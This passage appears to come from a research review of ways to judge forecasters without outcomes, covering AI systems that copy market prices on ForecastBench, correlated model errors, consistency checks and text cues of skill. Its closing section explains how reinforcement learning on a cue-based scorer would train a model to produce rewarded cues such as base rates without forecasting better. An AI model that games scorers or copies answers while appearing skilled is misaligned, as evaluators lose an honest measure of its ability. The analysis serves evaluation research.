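Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of rewarding honest answers without outcomes and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. The evidence that they make people more truthful is sparse and weak, partly because most participants cannot understand how their answers affect their reward. An organiser can still use the scores from these methods to weight answers without telling participants, but this only postpones the problem if participants later find out.

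### Weighting by agreement on 14 datasets

*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) tested whether scores of this kind improve a crowd's forecast. It used proxy scores, surrogate scores and three measures of how much people's answers agree beyond chance. On each question, it averaged only the forecasts of the top-ranked 10% of the whole group, or of the top ten people if that was more.

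The five scores gave average Brier scores of 0.111 to 0.115 across the 14 datasets, compared with 0.145 for a simple average of everyone's forecasts (halved to the 0 to 1 scale). The differences between the five were not statistically significant. The five scores largely selected the same people, so the choice of formula seems to matter less than comparing people across questions at all.

The gains depended heavily on how often the majority was right. The table groups the datasets by source and splits the seven from MIT by how accurate a majority vote was. Wang and colleagues based the proxy scores on a consensus from a statistical model that infers the answers from everyone's forecasts.

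| Datasets | Majority right | Average of everyone | Everyone, extremized | Average of those selected by proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (4) | 90–96% | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3) | 86–92% | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.080 |
| MIT, stronger majorities (3) | 72–76% | 0.171 | 0.213 | 0.082 |
| MIT, weaker majorities (4) | 58–68% | 0.231 | 0.301 | 0.240 |

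Selection halved the Brier score in the MIT datasets with stronger majorities but made the average slightly worse in those with weaker majorities. We would expect this from the cross term, because agreeing with the crowd is poor evidence of skill when the crowd is often wrong. Extremizing did even more harm in the datasets with weaker majorities, because it pushed wrong forecasts further from 50%.

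In the Good Judgment Project data, selecting people did no better than extremizing everyone's forecasts, although doing both reduced the score to 0.034. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, extremizing alone was better. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains there to people making fewer forecasts each, which leaves less evidence for ranking them.

Wang and colleagues could test minimal pivoting only on the seven MIT datasets, where it averaged 0.211, compared with 0.205 for the simple average and 0.172 for selection by proxy score. Lower scores are better, so asking people about others' answers was less useful than comparing their own answers across questions.

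All five scores assume that people's errors are independent once the outcome is fixed. Wang and colleagues warn against relying on the scores where this is clearly false, for example when forecasters discuss the questions first, or when they are machine predictors trained on similar data with similar methods. If six of ten forecasters are copies of one model that gives 60% when the right answer is 80%, the consensus will sit near 60% and the six copies will appear the most skilled.

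## AI forecasters that stay close to the market price

Closeness to the consensus predicted accuracy well among Good Judgment Project participants who could not see the consensus. ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI systems with human superforecasters, supplies a market price with many of its questions, so it can be used to study forecasters who can see the consensus. A system whose forecast is close to the price may have reached a similar estimate on its own or copied the price.

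### What ForecastBench gives its entrants

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, for which it publishes 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes two kinds of question. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of political violence. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its average for the previous year. Entrants receive the current value of the statistic and an explanation of it.

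The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. On the tournament leaderboard, where developers may use any tools, ForecastBench supplies the platform's price or crowd forecast, which is typically ten days old by the submission deadline. Models on a separate baseline leaderboard get neither tools nor prices.

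To adjust for difficulty, the tournament leaderboard takes the entrant's Brier score on each market question and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day of the deadline. Lower adjusted scores are better. Suppose the price is 70% and an entrant says 80%. The adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05 if the event happens and 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15 if it does not. An entrant who submits the deadline-day price scores zero.

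### The parity dispute

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyse their reasoning. It was also the first AI system the institute had named as ranking above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because AI systems have an advantage at looking up data and base rates.

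A test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. With values this high, the data do not rule out equal accuracy, which can happen when two forecasters are equally good or when there are too few data to tell them apart. The institute called the results more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

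Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published about a week later, objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and done little updating, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. It also argued that nobody had examined whether the top AI systems were forecasting independently or just aggregating market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead of AI.

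As evidence of copying, Good Judgment cited a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it had received. The figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute itself. In autumn 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 still led the other AI models on market questions after newer models had entered, and they attributed its lead to copying. It had submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had already quoted these figures in April 2026. The figures describe GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025, so they are not evidence about Cassi's system.

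The correlation is also weaker evidence of copying than it looks. If prices have a standard deviation of 35 points across questions, forecasts that differ from them randomly by about 4 points will correlate with them at 0.994. The exact matches and the tiny median distance are much stronger evidence.

Good Judgment also pointed to a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market trackers. Leaving the price out of the prompt is therefore not enough to prevent copying if a system can look it up.

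### Comparing 527 entrants with the price

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post from August, tested whether ForecastBench's entrants had improved on the market price, using the 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions each. Dominus resampled each entrant's questions 2,000 times to estimate how much luck could have affected its average adjusted score. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that 442 entrants were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

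The test used the market price at the deadline, which is ten days newer than the price entrants were shown, though Dominus describes the 442 as having done worse than the price they were shown. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer one has a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entrant that copied the price it was shown would therefore score 0.0076 worse than the deadline price on average, and with enough questions it could appear among the 442. Some of the 527 may not have received a price, since ForecastBench runs its own models both with and without one.

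A comparison with the supplied price is fairer. Dominus converted its score to the leaderboard's index, on which 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50. Copying the supplied price would score 70.93. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than that. Some of the other 69 may also be no better than the price, because this count doesn't allow for luck.

The copier scored 70.93. Superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher, and Cassi's system scored 5.67 points higher. Both also beat the newer deadline price, by 0.017 and 0.022 on the Brier scale, but these results are significant only without the correction for multiple tests. Dominus argues that neither result needs the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters in advance. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench had chosen as its human standard. It is less convincing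 for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had scored well, probably on many of the same questions.

The same analysis explains an odd change in the published scores. In April, superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August their index had fallen to 75.6, although nobody had changed their forecasts. The index is

100 × (1 − √(C + s))

where s is an entrant's adjusted score and C is the deadline price's average Brier score over all resolved market questions. The superforecasters' s stayed at −0.0173, but C rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as the pool of questions became harder. This lowered every index without changing the order of the entrants, so it does not explain why Cassi's system ranked higher.

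ForecastBench's paired runs give the clearest evidence of how much models depend on the market price. The institute ran its own models on identical questions with and without the price. Their median index was 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher still by submitting the price unchanged, so moving away from it made their forecasts worse on average.

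These runs do not show what outside developers' systems do. One anonymous system among the top 30 was within half a point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. But about half of all market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would often give similar answers anyway. Dominus therefore treats closeness to the price as resemblance, not proof of copying. The superforecasters had also seen prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". Any doubt that access to prices casts on the AI scores therefore extends, to some degree, to the human scores.

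The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that the deadline price is the right standard for tournament systems because those systems have tools. Dominus does not dispute the institute's parity claim and acknowledges that the institute had already disclosed the effects described in the post. The post recommends marking the score from copying the market price on the leaderboard, so that readers can see who has added anything.

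Metaculus runs another series of tournaments, which prevents bots from copying the professional forecasters they compete against. In spring 2026, it hid the professionals' predictions from the bots. On 99 shared questions, a team of the top ten bots finished 1.25 points behind ten professionals, compared with 20 points in the previous comparison. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a gap of only 0.26 points in the summer. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. The bots could still have looked up prices for similar questions elsewhere, but they came close to the professionals without seeing their answers. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

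### Starting from the price and improving on it

A forecaster can also start from the market price and add information. Bridgewater AIA Labs tested this with a system that searches for news, makes several forecasts and reconciles them. *AIA Forecaster* gives results for 76 ForecastBench market questions.

| Forecaster | Received the price | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | No | 0.116 |
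| Best earlier model on the whole benchmark | Yes | 0.109 |
| Language model without search | Yes | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | – | 0.096 |
| AIA system with search | No | 0.085 |
| AIA system with search | Yes | 0.075 |

The best earlier model was given the price in its prompt and would have done better by repeating it. Another earlier model matched the price's score of 0.096 on these questions, though it did worse than the best one on the whole benchmark. The AIA system beat the price without seeing it, and improved further when it did see it. The researchers had blocked it from visiting the main prediction-market sites, so its score of 0.085 is unlikely to come from copying. A proxy score based on the price would still have ranked a forecaster that copied the price above the AIA system.

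The price was harder to beat in a second test of 1,610 questions drawn from 322 actively traded markets. The AIA system scored 0.126 and the price 0.111 (lower is better), but a weighted average of the two scored 0.106. A forecaster can thus be less accurate than the market and still have information that the price does not reflect.

Both tests used events that had already happened, so search results could reveal the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* therefore warns against treating such backtests as conclusive evidence of parity. The AIA researchers estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five suspicious results, the Brier score on the wider benchmark rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. The system also scored 0.100 on 64 markets that closed after it made its forecasts, compared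 with 0.111 for the market price, but 64 markets are too few to establish a difference.

For 1,750 forecasts on open markets, the researchers used the price in place of the outcome, much as a proxy score does. The system scored 0.052 with search and 0.091 without it. On closed markets, its Brier scores against the actual outcomes were 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, so the version closer to the price was also the more accurate one. Agreement with the market still indicated skill when, as here, the researchers had hidden prices from both versions.

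The way a developer presents a price can also affect how a model uses it. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether companies would use particular words in earnings calls. Forecasts were better calibrated when the prompt presented the market probability as a baseline to evaluate, especially for mid-range prices. Combining the model's forecast with the price improved accuracy further.

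### Mistakes that AI forecasters share

Hiding the price prevents direct copying, but AI forecasters can still agree with each other without being accurate, because developers train them on much of the same text and often by similar methods. If that text leads every model to overestimate the chance of a ceasefire, their forecasts will be close together and all too high.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data. All three models tended to overestimate the probability of a yes.

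Part of this correlation comes from luck. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster has a large error in the same direction, including anyone who judged the odds correctly. Suppose two people forecast fair coin tosses, and each forecast is 20 points too high or too low at random. The shared luck has a variance of 0.25 and each person's own mistakes have a variance of 0.04. Their errors correlate at 0.25 / 0.29 = 0.86, even though their mistakes are independent.

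Luck probably explains less of Spiro's result. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, which is roughly the most that luck could have contributed to the models' errors, because the score also includes the crowd's own mistakes. The models' errors had a variance of about 0.16, so luck alone could produce a correlation of up to about 0.5, well short of 0.77. With luck at that limit, the correlation between the models' actual misjudgements would be about 0.5, and it would be higher if luck contributed less.

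Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from other research. The comparison is fair only if luck contributed a similar amount in both cases.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of luck by using questions with known answers. For each question, a model chose between a true statement and a false one, often a common misconception. The errors of two copies of the same small model had a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for two different small models.

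When N forecasters have errors that correlate at ρ, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent forecasters would:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more copies cannot raise this above 1.43 (1 / 0.70). Ten models with a correlation of 0.40 are worth about 2.2.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity between copies to preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people or other models prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Accuracy also rose, by ten percentage points in the larger version. The choice of questions may have raised all these correlations, since models trained on the same text are likely to absorb the same misconceptions.

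More accurate models may not make more independent errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes a study of more than 300 language models in which errors correlated most strongly among the larger and more accurate ones, even when they came from different companies. In the paper's own data on live trading decisions, the models shared a bias towards expecting prices to rise.

### What shared mistakes do to proxy scores

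Shared errors undermine proxy scores, which depend on the consensus's errors being unrelated to those of the forecasters being judged. Suppose each model in a large group is typically off by 20 percentage points from the right probability, a squared error of 0.04, and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their forecasts cancels the errors unique to each model and leaves the shared error. An ordinary model's proxy score is then (1 − ρ) × 0.04, because it differs from the consensus only by its unique error. A perfect forecaster outside the group scores ρ × 0.04, the square of the shared error.

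| Correlation between misjudgements | Ordinary model's proxy score | Perfect forecaster's proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| 0.4 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 0.012 | 0.028 |

Once the correlation passes 0.5, the perfect forecaster gets a worse proxy score than the ordinary models. The estimate from Spiro's data is about 0.5, which would put those three models near the threshold. Copies of a single model could easily exceed it.

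*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a real group of AI forecasters. The researchers used 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament to look for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models. The best combination took two forecasts from a model trained specifically for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points.

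Grok 4 ranked third in individual accuracy, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. A proxy score based on the group's consensus would probably have penalised it for this. The study used few questions and reported no confidence intervals, so the exact size of Grok 4's contribution is uncertain.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) reports a compatible result from 15 models without access to search. A regression trained on past questions gave larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were less like the others' (a correlation of 0.48), but the size of a model's weight had almost no relation to its accuracy (−0.08). With only 15 models, the correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance. Closeness to the models' average forecast would not have been a sign of skill, because on 94 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, that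 average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

A large crowd of AI forecasters does not solve the problem. In the summer Metaculus tournament, the top ten bots almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind them. An organiser who used the combined forecast of all the bots as the consensus would measure everyone against a forecast much worse than that of the best bots.

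A market price set mainly by people is a safer standard for AI forecasters, provided that the AI forecasters can't see it and that people make different mistakes. But AI systems now trade on prediction markets, and people may consult them before forecasting. Spiro looked for signs of AI influence on people's forecasts in 179 Metaculus questions open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, but no significant effect remained after allowing for both moving towards the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and it covers a period when far fewer forecasters used AI.

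## Coherence, updating habits and written reasons

A forecaster can copy a market price by typing one number. Other signs of skill take people much more work: giving consistent probabilities across related questions, updating forecasts as news arrives, and weighing the evidence in writing. That work may partly explain why these signs correlate with accuracy, but software can now produce all of them in seconds.

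### Probabilities that fit together

A set of forecasts is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. Giving a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning is incoherent, because the two should add up to 100%. One measure of incoherence is the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set. In this example the nearest set is 50% and 50%, so the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14.

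The Good Judgment Project's website forced the probabilities on each question to add up to 100%, so researchers can learn little about coherence from its data. They can give people a separate test instead. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that scores on an 18-item coherence scale correlated at −0.50 with forecasting error, and scores on a nine-item version at −0.39. In the same research, scores on numeracy and reasoning tests correlated with error at −0.28 to −0.34.

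Incoherence does little direct harm to a Brier score. Whether the candidate wins or loses, one of the two 60% forecasts scores 0.16 and the other 0.36, for a total of 0.52. Changing both forecasts to 50% always lowers the total to 0.50, but that is an improvement of only 0.01 per forecast. The correlation of −0.50 therefore probably reflects careful reasoning, which helps people with both the scale and the forecasts.

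### Consistency checks for AI forecasters

A language model can answer a question and its opposite in separate runs, with no memory of the other answer, whereas a person who answers both in one sitting will probably notice the connection. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this to build ten checks, each based on a rule that any sensible set of forecasts should obey. For example, two wordings of the same question should get the same answer.

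To score a violation, they treat the forecasts as prices at which the forecaster has to trade. If the prices conflict, a trader can make a profit whatever happens, and the score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For an event with forecast a and its opposite with forecast b, this comes to

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the two forecasts get an inconsistency score of 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to a total ten points away from 100%, but they score 0.057 because the same gap counts for more near 0% and 100%.

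The researchers tested eight models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and dropped any forecaster that did worse than always forecasting 50%. One set of questions came from Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote the other from news articles. The table shows how strongly consistency violations correlated with Brier scores across forecasters. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

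| Check | Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both events | P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A) or P(B), or be too low | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same question, same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
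| Either event | P(A or B) cannot be below P(A) or P(B), or be too high | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second way of scoring violations, based on how far they exceed random variation, gave combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Some correlation is expected because better models tend to be better at everything, but errors on a general-knowledge exam correlated with Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38. The 0.92 is the highest of many correlations from a small group of forecasters and would probably shrink in a new test.

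A forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that one who always says 50% passes several, including negation and paraphrase. The rules imply that this forecaster passes seven of the ten checks and fails three. Two of those three are the conditional checks, which it fails because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three failed checks had correlations of 0.63 to 0.75, and the other seven had correlations of −0.36 to 0.54. A check seems more informative when a forecaster cannot pass it by staying near 50%, although the pattern is less clear on the platform questions.

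A slightly cleverer imitator could pass all ten. It would treat every basic event as an independent coin toss and calculate the rest, giving 25% to "A and B" and 75% to "A or B". These forecasts are perfectly coherent, but they score 0.25 on the basic questions, the same as always saying 50%.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their system asked GPT-4o-mini a question and some logically related ones, then adjusted the answers until they agreed. Repeating the process reduced violations of the check used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably reduce violations of other checks or improve accuracy. The lack of a reliable improvement in accuracy is unsurprising given the arithmetic above, since resolving a 20-point conflict between a forecast and its opposite gains only 0.01 per forecast. The researchers warn that a model trained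 to be consistent could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting better.

### Updating often and in small steps

Atanasov and Himmelstein measure updating in three ways. Frequency is the number of forecasts a person makes on a question, ignoring any that repeat the previous one. Size is the average distance between one forecast and the next, ignoring repeats. Confirmation is the share of forecasts that are repeats.

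In the sample of 515 Good Judgment Project participants, people who updated often and in small steps tended to be more accurate. Update frequency on one half of the questions correlated at −0.32 with error on the other half, and update size correlated at 0.45. Confirmation had almost no relation to error (0.03). People who attempted more questions tended to be less accurate (0.25), so accuracy seems to depend on the attention a person gives to each question rather than on overall activity.

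Frequency and size are partly two views of the same habit. If a forecaster responds correctly to evidence, their squared revisions on a question should add up, on average, to

p(1 − p)

where p is the first forecast and the last revision is the jump to 0% or 100% when the question resolves. For someone who starts at 50%, the total is 0.25. A person who never looks at the question again makes up that total in one jump of 50 points. A person who follows the news might reach it in 25 revisions of ten points each. Forecasters whose revisions add up to more than the evidence justifies are probably overreacting, and a measure of this excess movement correlated at 0.30 with error on the other half of the questions.

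Updating habits can be taught, at least indirectly. The updating study randomly assigned about half of its subjects to an hour of forecasting training, according to its researchers' article in Scientific American. The trained group then updated more often and in smaller steps, and was more accurate. But the training could have improved people's judgment and changed their updating habits separately, so the experiment does not show that small updates cause accuracy.

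A forecaster can imitate frequent, careful updating with little loss of accuracy. If news raised its estimate from 60% to 80%, a program could make 20 one-point revisions within a few minutes instead of a single 20-point revision, with almost no effect on its score. If the organiser counts only one revision a day, the program has to spread them over 20 days. Its published forecast then lags behind its actual estimate, which worsens the expected Brier score by an average of 0.012 on those days. Averaged over a question open for 81 days, the median in the Good Judgment Project, the loss is 0.003.

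Even an honest AI forecaster's updates may be a poor guide to how closely it follows the news. A developer can schedule it to answer every question once a day, which fixes how often it updates. Its answers will also vary from run to run. If their standard deviation is five points, two successive answers will differ by almost six points on average even when nothing has happened. Averaging 25 runs a day would cut that to about one point, so the size of updates would depend partly on how much computing the developer paid for.

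### What accurate forecasters write

In 2019, participants in a US intelligence tournament forecast whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile that summer. One wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of such a missile was in 2017. The second forecaster took what psychologists call the outside view, which starts from how often similar events (the comparison class) have happened.

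In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues tested whether people who write this way are more accurate. They trained a program to recognise comparison classes from words such as "last", "year", "average" and "data". They used other software to score how far each text dealt with conflicting considerations ("however") or added reasons for one side ("moreover"). The first study covered 485 paid online workers in the 2019 tournament. The second used 1,948 records from the Good Judgment Project, each covering one person's forecasts in one year. Negative figures indicate an association with better accuracy.

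| Feature of the text | Correlation with error, 2019 tournament | Correlation with error, Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| Conflicting considerations | −0.20 | −0.28 |
| Reasons on one side | −0.11 | −0.23 |
| Word count | −0.12 | −0.22 |
| Tentative words | −0.17 | −0.03 |
| Words about the future | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Longer texts can contain more of these features, and in the 2019 data word count correlated at over 0.70 with the use of comparison classes and both kinds of reasoning. Comparison classes and conflicting considerations still predicted accuracy significantly better than length did in both studies. Tentative words were a sign of skill in only one of the two tournaments.

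Each link has a plausible explanation. Looking up past cases gives a forecaster a sensible starting point, and considering the other side guards against overconfidence. Length is probably mostly a sign of effort. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, a later analysis of Good Judgment Project texts, reports that people who wrote more tended to be more accurate (−0.24), but that the length of a single explanation had essentially no relation to the accuracy of its forecast.

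*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared explanations by the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate of 2,284 forecasters on the public platform Good Judgment Open. The accurate group wrote more, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks against 47, and their texts were harder to read. They used more numbers and nouns, quoted outside sources more often, referred more to the past and expressed more uncertainty. The less accurate group used more verbs and more emotional language, and wrote more about the present and future. The paper reported whether these differences were statistically significant but gave no correlation coefficients for them, so their strength is hard to compare with the figures in the table.

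They also found that more hedging can indicate lower accuracy within one person's work. In 16,044 notes by 19 financial analysts, each analyst's more accurate earnings forecasts came with fewer uncertain statements. Good forecasters may hedge more than others overall, but they hedge most when they have reason to. Someone who adds "perhaps" to every sentence copies the high overall rate of hedging but loses the variation that tracks accuracy.

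### Can a reader tell who is accurate?

Zong and colleagues trained several programs to identify which of the two groups a forecaster belonged to from their text. The programs were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the groups grew to the top 1,000 and bottom 1,000, accuracy fell to about 65%, because more of the forecasters were close to average.

The researchers then used only the first explanation each person had written. Of the 50 forecasters that their best programs ranked highest, 70% were in the more accurate half. Ranking people by the Brier score of their first forecast gave 64%. One explanation was at least as informative as one resolved question, but a single Brier score is a weak benchmark because it is mostly luck.

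*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* describes a more ambitious test. The researchers wrote descriptions of 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics, oversimplifying or relying on gut feeling. GPT-4o then rated 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project for each pattern, at a cost of about $400. The researchers fitted a formula that combined these ratings into one score, which correlated at −0.51 with forecasters' error, compared with −0.39 for a score built from older text-analysis tools. For single forecasts, the correlations were −0.19 and −0.06.

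The score was much better for identifying poor forecasts than excellent ones. Among single forecasts, nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came in the bottom third of scores, and accuracy differed little between the middle and top thirds.

The project had also collected other forecasters' ratings of how useful some of these explanations were. The researchers repeated the comparison with a later study, using the formula they had fitted to the older data. The later study's questions resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended.

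| Correlation with error | Good Judgment Project, single forecasts | Good Judgment Project, forecasters | Later study, single forecasts | Later study, forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from GPT-4o's ratings | −0.23 | −0.50 | −0.16 | −0.46 |
| Human ratings | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.19 | −0.33 |

Human readers in the Good Judgment Project gave too much credit to long written reasons. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, a measure that had almost no relation to accuracy. They also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, one of the clearest warning signs in the data, and they often disagreed with one another.

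But the comparison favours the model in two ways. First, GPT-4o saw both the forecast and the explanation, while the human raters in the Good Judgment Project saw only the explanation. Only GPT-4o could therefore check whether the two matched, which was the pattern with the largest positive weight. Second, the researchers fitted the formula to predict accuracy, whereas the human raters were judging usefulness. In the later study, which asked raters how much an explanation helped them update their own forecasts, people did slightly better than the model on single forecasts.

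The later study also helps to address the concern that hindsight influenced the ratings. GPT-4o's training data probably covered the events of 2011 to 2015, so it might have rated an explanation as biased because the forecast had failed. The training data could not have covered the events of summer 2025, and the correlations were only slightly lower for those forecasts.

### Reasons written to order

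All of these explanations came from people, most of whom gained little by making them look good. But in an experiment in its fourth year, the Good Judgment Project told some forecasters that it would judge them by how well their explanations followed its training guidelines, the first of which was to use comparison classes. Karvetski and colleagues report the results, with accuracy as a standardized score in which higher is better.

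| Trained forecasters in year four | Average words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 46 | 0.01 |
| Individuals judged on their explanations | 62 | 0.00 |
| Teams | 54 | 0.21 |
| Teams judged on their explanations | 73 | 0.18 |

People judged on their explanations wrote over a third more and forecast no better. In an analysis of all four years, judging people this way increased the use of comparison classes about as much as training did, after allowing for length, but improved accuracy less than half as much. The gain was this small even though the guidelines were good advice and the forecasters had to find a comparison class before they could write about one.

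In the fourth year covered by the same data, forecasters could tick a box to say that they had considered a comparison class, which took almost no effort. Ticking it correlated at −0.15 with error, about half as strongly as the program's measure of comparison-class use in their written reasons (−0.33). The two measures agreed only weakly with each other (0.29).

A language model can write about a comparison class almost as easily as it can tick the box. If a developer asks for a base rate, two opposing considerations and a cautious conclusion, the model will supply them for any forecast. Asking for these may sometimes improve the model's forecasts, as the prompt experiments by Schoenegger and colleagues hinted, but the text will contain a base rate whether or not the forecasts improve.

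There is less evidence on explanations written by AI forecasters. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of models that forecast prediction-market questions, used a language model to rate their reasoning by how well they chose sources, extracted and combined evidence, matched the forecast to the reasoning and recognised uncertainty. GPT-5 scored clearly higher than the other models, in line with its forecasting results. Human raters who used the same instructions on a random 170 predictions gave similar ratings, which differed from the language model's by less than half a point out of four on average.

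That agreement shows that the judge applied the instructions much as people do, but not that either can recognise an accurate forecast. People can favour features unrelated to accuracy, as the Good Judgment Project's raters did. A comparison between models also cannot separate good reasoning from a generally more capable writer. In a harder test, a single model would write the best case it can for each of two forecasts on the same question, one from a strong forecaster and one from a weak one. If a judge could still tell which forecast was more accurate, it would have to be responding to something other than the writing.

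## What training on a cue-based scorer would produce

Rewarding base rates in training can make a model include them in all its later forecasts, whether or not anyone asks for them, while asking for one in a prompt changes only that answer. A developer with few resolved questions might be tempted to train this way. For example, the score that researchers built from GPT-4o's ratings of written explanations would be a convenient reward because, once fitted, it needs no outcomes and costs less than a cent per explanation.

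### How a reward changes a forecaster

Turtel and colleagues used a typical form of reinforcement learning to train AI forecasters on resolved questions. For each question, the model read summaries of news from before the forecast date and wrote eight responses, each ending in a probability. A program scored each probability against the outcome and subtracted the group's average score. The algorithm then made responses that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

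The table shows a smaller case, with four forecasts on one question and the negative Brier score as the reward. Each figure is a forecast's reward minus the group's average. The last column gives the average of that difference over many such questions if the right probability is 70%.

| Forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 |
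| 60% | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 |
| 70% | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 |
| 80% | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 |

On any single question, the algorithm pushes the model in the wrong direction. It boosts the 80% forecast most if the event happens and the 50% forecast most if it does not. The honest forecast of 70% does best only over many questions.

Training can teach a model to produce the cues a scorer rewards even if the model has no intent to deceive and no information about the scorer. If some of its responses happen to mention a base rate and those responses score slightly higher, the algorithm makes them more likely, so the next batch contains more of them. A person usually has to work out how a scoring rule operates in order to game it, but in training, random variation between responses is enough to reveal what the rule rewards.

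### The best report when the reward includes a cue

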